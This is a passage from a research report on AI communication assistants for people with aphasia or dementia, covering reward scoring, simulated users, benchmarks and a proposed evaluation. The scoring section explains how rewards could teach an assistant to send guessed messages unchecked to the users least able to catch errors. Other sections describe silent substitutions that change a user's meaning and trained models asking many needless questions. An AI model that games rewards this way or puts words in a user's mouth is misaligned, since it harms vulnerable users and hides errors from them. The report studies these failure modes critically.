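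- users who accept some wrong guesses, at rates covering the 2% to 63% that Durfee and Harnish found
- users who reject right guesses, don't answer, or become less careful as the questions mount up
- users who have lost the thread, for whom there is no hidden ending and the right outcome is to send nothing

The assistant could wait, ask, offer a guess or send a message. This scoring uses invented numbers, on roughly the scale of the lunch message in the expected-cost rule:

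*score = 20 if the right message arrives − 40 if a wrong one does − 5 per interruption − 4 per question or guess − 1 per 10 seconds of waiting*

Every question carries a penalty of 4, whether or not it is needed. A useful question offsets the penalty by helping the right message arrive.

In one simulated conversation, the father says "Sunday... I don't..." and pauses. The assistant waits, and after 20 seconds he says "car, no, what's it called?" The assistant offers "You don't have a lift?" and he says yes. The assistant then shows him "I don't have a lift on Sunday" with his daughter's name and asks whether to send it. He agrees, and the right message arrives. The assistant earns 20 points but loses 2 for waiting and 8 for its two questions, leaving a score of 10.

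The table compares this with four other ways the same conversation could go.

| What happens | Message | Interruption | Questions | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, offers "lift", checks and sends | +20 | 0 | −8 | −2 | **+10** |
| Offers a refusal too early, he rejects it, then as above | +20 | −5 | −12 | −2 | **+1** |
| Waits a minute and never helps | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | **−6** |
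| Sends a refusal during the first pause | −40 | −5 | 0 | 0 | **−45** |
| Waits, offers a refusal, and he accepts it twice | −40 | 0 | −8 | −2 | **−50** |

The average is −18. If the program compares each total with the average, as M R and colleagues do, the second conversation is 19 points above it. Training would then reinforce everything the assistant did in that conversation, including the interruption. Bao and colleagues' approach is better suited here because it compares what the assistant did at the same point in different conversations. It would compare cutting in during the first pause with waiting during that pause.

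The scores can also reward the assistant for not asking when it should. Suppose a user accepts every guess, right or wrong. If 90% of the assistant's guesses are right, sending them without asking scores an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40, or 14. Asking twice first produces the same messages but scores only 6. The assistant would therefore learn to send messages without asking for the people least able to catch its mistakes. Larger penalties for wrong messages would only move the point at which this happens. It is safer to prevent the assistant from sending a whole message without asking, both during training and afterwards.

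### How training could go wrong

An assistant trained to ask questions may ask too many. Wu and colleagues tested their assistant on a new set of questions, some of them ambiguous.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, original | 16% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1, trained with CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

If one request in ten is ambiguous, the trained model will ask about 30 questions per 100 requests, about 25 of them unnecessary. One person in the writing study, where participants could type freely, complained that the assistant "asked me to repeat information I had already given it", and someone who had taken a minute to produce each word would have more reason to complain.

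The questions can also become too long. In simulations with a fixed number of questions, M R and colleagues found that training made each question 22 to 37 words longer. The simulated user could read questions of any length without effort. Training an assistant for people with aphasia should penalize words as well as questions, or limit each question to about ten words.

Simulated users usually answer questions better than real people do. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), for instance, the simulated user always knows what they meant and answers in one sentence. If they can't answer from the information they have, they say "That is irrelevant." Real people may answer the wrong question, change their minds or say "Monday" when they mean Wednesday.

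Making the simulated user less reliable creates a different problem. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) replaced a strong simulator with weaker ones. When GPT-4o played the user, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests. When a small model played the user, the assistant did so on 46%, probably because the small model's answers sometimes contradicted the goal it had been given, and the assistant learned that asking didn't help.

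That lesson would be right for some users and harmful for others. If the simulated father accepts wrong guesses because real people do, the assistant should learn to check his answers or ask in another way. If he accepts them because the small model playing him no longer follows the message, the assistant is learning from a software fault. Designers should set the error rates deliberately and check that the simulator otherwise follows the hidden message.

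Training with users who behave more realistically doesn't guarantee a better assistant either. M R and colleagues trained a second assistant with users who could lose patience and stop answering. When both assistants faced impatient users, the second recovered 65.9% of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

Real conversations could improve the simulators, but *MIMESIS* (2026) points out that ordinary chat logs rarely show why people wrote what they did or what they thought of the reply. Its simulator also learned from a collection in which users reported their reasons and reactions. People with severe aphasia would struggle to give such reports because of the same language difficulty the assistant is meant to address.

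Data is also scarce and often private. Someone who manages ten messages a day would need more than five years to collect as many as Weinberg did in seven months. His model also occasionally suggested intimate details of his life in front of the wrong people. People who let researchers record their speech may not want a company to train products on it, and someone with dementia may be unable to give informed consent. Training on invented messages, and using recordings only for the timing of pauses and the pattern of errors, would reduce the risk of exposing private details.

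### Letting users set the behaviour

An app can enforce some of this behaviour without any training of the model. It can block sending until the user presses a button, whatever the model produces. It can also hide suggestions until the user asks for help, or show only single words. These rules work from the first day, even if the model has learned nothing about aphasia.

A rule such as "never send without asking" belongs in the software that controls sending, because a rule there is more dependable than an instruction to the model. Wu and colleagues found that telling the original model to ask questions brought small gains and some needless repetition. Bao and colleagues' instruction made their model ask more questions but didn't make it succeed more often.

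Settings are useful when preferences vary between people or over a day. A woman with ALS might have a morning setting that waits and an evening one that offers whole sentences. The adjustment in AdaptDuplex could give her a slider for how readily a voice assistant speaks. She shouldn't have to read a page of options to choose a setting. The app could let her try the same short conversation with two settings and keep the one she prefers.

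Settings have limits, though. Someone with dementia may forget that a setting exists, and a carer may change it for their own convenience. Setting the assistant to offer a guess after ten seconds also doesn't ensure that the guess is sensible. Training would still have to teach the model which question to ask and how to use the answer.

Most people never change their settings, so the defaults matter. A cautious default would be for the assistant to wait with a visible sign that it is listening, offer help when the user asks, and never send a whole message without the user's approval. Someone who can't press a button or ask for help would need a different default, such as a short offer of help after a pause that is long for that person.

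### What developers' published rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. A new part called "consider context carefully" covers how conversations and memories should inform that understanding, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

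This could encourage completion, since an assistant that remembers the father's last five refusals has more reason to predict a sixth. But the document limits what a model may do with its predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may help a user reflect, but it shouldn't treat an expected choice as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's example is someone who might regret sending an angry email. The same reasoning seems to rule out texting the daughter a refusal just because her father was likely to send one.

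Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance on unclear requests as covering every reading where possible and seeking clarification as needed. An assistant can cover two readings of a factual question by giving two answers, but it can't text the father's daughter both an acceptance and a refusal, so it would have to ask him.

Under an earlier version of the Spec, models were supposed to state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this among the guidelines, the weakest kind of rule, which context can override. Users can also explicitly override many stronger defaults, so an instruction such as "don't finish my sentences" is consistent with the Spec's structure.

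Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character and judgement, as Mowshowitz notes in comparing the two. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

None of these passages mentions aphasia, dementia or any other condition that impairs speech. They concern finished requests that could mean several things, whereas the father hasn't finished making his. They also don't specify how long to wait, how many guesses to offer or what to do when a yes is unreliable. Even where there is a published rule, a model may not follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

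## Testing whether the user's own meaning got through

A model may not follow its developer's rules, so designers need to test what an assistant does when a real user stops mid-sentence. Most importantly, they need to check whether the message that arrives is the one the user meant, which the usual measures of communication aids don't record.

### What the usual measures reward

Common metrics can be high even when the message isn't what the user meant. Words per minute counts every word sent, whether the user or the assistant chose it. The keystroke savings score is high when a few taps produce a long message. The acceptance rate counts every suggestion a user takes, including those they misread. Similarity to a reference sentence can stay high even when one word reverses the meaning.

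Keystroke savings are often calculated rather than measured by having people type. Gaines and Vertanen imagine someone whose eye tracker takes one second per selection. An average sentence would take that person about 40 seconds without prediction, 16 seconds with an n-gram model and 13.1 seconds with their best language model. The calculation assumes that the user makes no errors and always makes the best use of the predictions, so it can estimate how quickly someone could write the right sentence but not how often they would send a wrong one.

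Suppose two assistants help the father tell his daughter that he has no lift. The reference sentence is "I don't have a lift on Sunday". The first assistant offers "time" and "plans", which he rejects, and then "lift", which he accepts. He sends "No lift Sunday" after 45 seconds and ten actions. The second offers a whole sentence, which he misreads and sends after 20 seconds and four actions. All the figures are invented.

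| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Message sent | "No lift Sunday" | "I don't have time on Sunday" |
| Words per minute | 4 | 18 |
| Keystroke savings | 29% | 85% |
| Suggestions accepted | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Similarity to the reference | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| His meaning got through | Yes | No |

The second assistant does better on all four measures, even though its sentence leaves the daughter thinking her father is too busy to see her. The sentence's extra words raise both the assistant's speed and its keystroke savings.

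### Ways to check the meaning

Frisch and colleagues argue that speed should be measured alongside accuracy, and that what counts as accurate depends on the situation. Exact wording may matter in one conversation and only the gist in another. They propose several checks that each catch different mistakes.

One way to test this is to judge the messages afterwards, using a language model or embeddings to decide whether the meaning survived. A language model should detect a missing "not" more reliably than embeddings do, but it may also pass messages that should fail. In *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?*, Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2026) had four small models mark which words were accurate, relevant and informative in 16 descriptions of one picture. When given worked examples, three of the models reached average F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.82.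 F1 combines the share of qualifying words a model found with the share of its choices that were right.

Those scores are less impressive than they sound, because human raters had credited 1,191 of the 1,893 words, so a program that credited every word would score about 0.77. The models credited too many words and did worst on severe aphasia. Current models are far stronger and would probably do better, but researchers would still need to check a sample by hand, because a model that credits words too readily is likely to miss substitutions.

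Another check is to track the corrections people make while using the system, but this misses errors they didn't notice or didn't have the energy to fix.

Researchers can also look at what happens after the message is sent. If a father messages his daughter because he wants a lift and she arrives with the car, the message seems to have worked, but she might have offered anyway. A good test task therefore needs several plausible outcomes, only one of which matches what the user wanted.

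For everyday use, Frisch and colleagues suggest that users review their own logs and rate how accurate each message was and how much control they kept. This is the only check on their list in which users assess real messages sent from home. However, it depends on users' memory and reading, and it can't reveal an idea that a user has mistaken for their own. Reviewing messages on the same day would at least make them easier to remember.

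Frisch and colleagues call measuring intent "a significant methodological challenge". In a laboratory, researchers can tell people what to communicate, but at home only the user knows the intended message. Many studies have participants copy set phrases, which makes errors easy to count but skips the step of turning a thought into words, which aphasia impairs. Letting people write whatever they like restores that step but leaves researchers with no correct answer to compare the message with. Asking participants to describe a picture that the assistant can't see solves both problems, because the researchers know what it shows and the participants still have to find the words.

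### What current benchmarks cover

Existing benchmarks test parts of this problem. Some measure when a voice system speaks, and others measure whether a model asks about an unclear request.

Researchers haven't agreed on a standard test of turn-taking, according to *What Did I Just Say?* (2026), but many use the Full-Duplex-Bench series. Its first version includes 353 samples of users pausing, 137 of them synthetic (*An LLM Is All You Need*, 2026). Later versions added background speech, longer conversations and real hesitant speech.

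The newest version, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses recordings of 12 native and non-native English speakers making 100 requests. The six voice systems tested had interruption rates from 13.5% to 47.9%. The best system, GPT-Realtime, completed 60% of all tasks and 56% of those with a pause. In the paper's figures, pauses were the weakest category only for GPT-Realtime, although Lin and colleagues say this was true of most systems. The other five did worse on false starts or self-corrections. The pause scores seem to come from only 18 recordings.

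*TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, shows the trade-off more clearly. It tested 14 systems on 30 hours of conversation between voice actors. The table shows four of the systems. VAP is a model that predicts who will speak next.

| System | Ended the turn during a pause | Caught the real ending | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, silence timer | 52.5% | 95.5% | 0.28 seconds |
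| OpenAI, wording-based | 1.8% | 30.3% | 0.79 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 2.2% | 65.7% | 1.23 seconds |
| VAP | 5.5% | 84.5% | 0.37 seconds |

VAP did well, but the scoring would penalise an assistant designed for the father. A system gets credit only if it reacts within three seconds of the real ending. That is reasonable for these speakers, whose median pause lasted half a second. But an assistant that always waited five seconds, to suit someone with aphasia, would get no credit.

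One benchmark, *VocalBench-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), cites Parkinson's disease and stroke as reasons for testing 22 speech models on disfluent questions. But all the speech was synthetic, and even at the "severe" level, the inserted pauses lasted no more than 0.9 seconds, whereas Leaman and Archer counted a silence as effortful only after two seconds.

Tests of other skills do include real speakers with speech impairments. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tests transcription, and *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* uses podcast clips labelled for stuttering. Those clips last three seconds, too short to show whether an assistant would wait through a long block.

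Benchmarks on clarification mostly use typed requests. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes AskBench, which hides the original question from the model under test. A second model plays the user and reveals only what the tested model asks for. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), HiL-Bench penalises both needless questions and failures to seek help. Counting questions is worthwhile because extra ones often bring no benefit. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained for software tasks matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

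A test also has to record what the assistant does. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered without asking for clarification when they were simply given the question. An assistant might likewise call "Sunday... I don't..." ambiguous when asked to judge it, yet complete the sentence when a user says it.

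None of the descriptions of these turn-taking and clarification tests mentions participants with aphasia or dementia.

### Why stand-ins are not enough

Fluent volunteers are easier to recruit, but tests with them can give the opposite result from tests with the intended users. SpeakFaster slowed people without disabilities when they composed their own replies, but the first man with ALS to use it wrote faster. A volunteer can also imitate a ten-second pause and still have the word "lift" ready when the assistant asks for it.

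*Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) studies how to predict messages from initials, using synthetic data and conversations from paid online workers. The paper acknowledges that these may not reflect what AAC users mean or the errors they make.

Simulated users tend to make an assistant look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the real people. They were also too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, which raised the assistants' success rates.

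Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing the model that played the user could change an assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. They may be even poorer substitutes for people with aphasia, whose speech probably differs more from what these models produce.

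Designers may also mistake a simulation for the experience of disabled people. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites research in which exercises that simulate disability lowered people's opinion of what disabled people can do. Simulated users are still useful for finding obvious faults before a tired person has to deal with them.

### A hidden-target test with toy rooms

Hidden-target tests exposed facilitated communication, and researchers have adapted the idea to aphasia. *Face-to-Face Communication in Aphasia* (Doedens, Bose and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which 16 people with mild to very severe aphasia each sat across a low barrier from a partner. Both had the same toy living room. One room contained five items in set positions, and the person on that side had to get the partner to copy the arrangement by speaking, gesturing, drawing or using a communication aid.

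The researcher left during the task, and the pair pressed a button when they had finished. Two judges then compared photographs of the rooms and scored the match out of 20. When people with aphasia gave the instructions, the median score was 16.2, compared with 18.3 for people without aphasia. The photographs showed what had got through without relying on a participant to confirm it.

The study also shows how partners can complicate the results. Each person worked with someone they knew and then with a stranger, who was the familiar partner of another participant with similar aphasia. When giving instructions, people with aphasia finished faster with the stranger and were about as accurate. But everyone worked with the familiar partner first, to avoid making people anxious, and had six rounds of practice before meeting the stranger, so the faster times don't prove that strangers are easier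 to talk to. A toy room also gives a spouse little chance to use shared memories like those that helped M guess "okra".

### A proposed test for assistants

The following proposal adapts this design to an assistant, and nobody has run it.

Participants would include people with aphasia, dementia or severe fatigue. Each would receive a picture card that the assistant can't see and try to convey its message. The card would have no caption, so it wouldn't supply the words, and it would stay in view, so nobody would fail because they forgot it. Participants with fatigue but no language impairment could receive short facts instead.

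The cards would come in three kinds:

- likely messages, such as a man who is ill in bed and can't come to lunch
- unlikely messages, such as a man who can't come because a neighbour has borrowed his shoes
- negations, such as a man at the table with no cake, paired with a card on which he has some

Each participant would try all four responses: waiting, asking, offering a guess and silent completion. The same model would supply all the guesses. With two cards of each kind for each response, everyone would send 24 messages over several short sessions. The order of the responses would vary between participants so that practice and tiredness didn't favour any one response. People with fatigue would need sessions both early and late in the day.

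The messages would go to a receiver in another room who hadn't seen the card. The receiver would choose between the correct picture, its opposite, the message a model would rate most likely and one other picture, or say "I can't tell". An unclear fragment would then count as a failure to communicate, while a clear but wrong message could count as a substitution. The log would record whether the assistant or the user produced the wrong words. Nothing would reach the user's family, so silent completion could do no harm outside the test.

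| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Messages conveyed | The receiver picks the correct picture |
| Substitutions the user missed | The assistant's wrong words go out and the user doesn't object, even after a read-back |
| Interruptions | Video shows the assistant speaking while the user is still trying |
| Time | Seconds from the first attempt until the message goes out |
| Effort | Words spoken, selections and switch presses, plus a picture scale for tiredness |
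| Sense of ownership | "Was that your message?", answered on a visual scale |

A good model may make too few wrong guesses for researchers to measure how often a person would accept one. Researchers could plant wrong guesses, tell participants beforehand that some guesses will be wrong, and leave the messages with planted guesses out of the success rate.

Evaluators should also report results for the three kinds of message separately. Suppose an assistant conveys 95% of likely messages and 20% of unlikely ones. If four-fifths of the test messages are likely, its overall score is 80%, which hides how often it fails users who have something unusual to say.

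Measuring rare errors would take a large study. Twenty people would send 120 messages with each response. Even if none of the 120 was a missed substitution, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 messages with no missed substitutions, or more if the errors came mainly from a few people.

A helper who operates the device must not see the card either. In some rounds, the helper could be shown a different card, as in the tests of facilitated communication. The choice of receiver also affects the result, because a daughter who knows that her father no longer drives can make sense of a poor message. Researchers should try both strangers and relatives, since a stranger would give a stricter test of what the words conveyed and a relative would show how they work at home.

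### Consent and opinions

People with impaired language must be able to agree to or refuse such a study, and to say what they thought of the assistant. Aphasia can hide a person's ability to make decisions, because the usual assessments rely on language. *Informed Consent in Patients with Aphasia* (Brunasso, Maugeri and colleagues, 2026) found only nine relevant studies, which suggest that pictures, simpler language and other ways of answering can reveal an ability that ordinary interviews miss. But the evidence is thin and includes many interviews and individual cases.

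Recent projects show what this support can involve. *Bridging the digital divide for people with aphasia* describes a project that trained its software developers as well as its researchers to communicate with participants. The team can accept spoken consent in front of a witness and asks for consent again at each stage. In *Better Conversations Communication Partner Training for Progressive and Non‐Progressive Aphasia*, therapists used video, pictures, repetition and short sentences, and every participant could then give informed written consent. *Protocol for a feasibility study evaluating a supported self-management intervention* describes the StarStep study, which first assesses each person's language skills so that staff can adapt how they support the decision.

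Researchers also need to check that people have understood. In *Comprehensive quality assessment for aphasia rehabilitation after stroke*, participants must correctly answer a series of yes-or-no questions about the study. If they can't, a proxy may decide for them. Some of the correct answers should be no, to catch people who agree by default. Asking people to point to the picture of what will happen would be a useful second check.

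There is less guidance for dementia. *Complex and alternate consent pathways in clinical trials* notes that most research on consent and communication disability concerns stroke aphasia or intellectual disability. Doedens and colleagues excluded people with dementia and people whose comprehension was too poor for them to consent. If tests of assistants do the same, they will leave out many of the users least able to notice a substitution. Even where the law allows a representative to consent for someone, researchers should explain the test to that person and stop if the person seems unwilling.

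Gathering opinions takes preparation too. For *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, researchers sent interview questions three days in advance and used storyboards to explain what AI could do. Two of the seven people in the first interviews had never heard of AI, and another was unsure what it could do. In the second stage, working prototypes gave participants something concrete to judge. One man attended with his mother, who explained that he sends emojis because he doesn't type. Her account is useful, but researchers should record which answers came from him and which from her.

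Participants also described help they already liked. One kept repeating "grad" until someone said, "Oh, you mean graduation." Another's husband asks questions such as "Do you mean chicken?" In both cases, the helper offered a guess and could be told it was wrong.

Other methods depend less on speech. In *Do-It-Yourself AAC*, Lee and Valencia (2026) worked with eight people who had mild to moderate aphasia. Participants sorted cards to show which AI functions they found useful, then designed their own tools by joining puzzle blocks whose shapes showed which functions could connect. All five people who attended the workshop built at least one design, although fatigue and the amount of language involved still caused difficulties. They broadly liked functions that suggested or finished sentences. Participants across the study disagreed about whether AI should speak for them. One welcomed the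 idea, while another feared it would slow recovery.

Before the test, participants could also use card sorting to show what they want from the assistant, for example by ranking "fast", "less tiring", "my own words" and "the right meaning". Someone who ranks "less tiring" first may reasonably prefer an assistant that conveys slightly fewer messages, and a group average would hide that preference.
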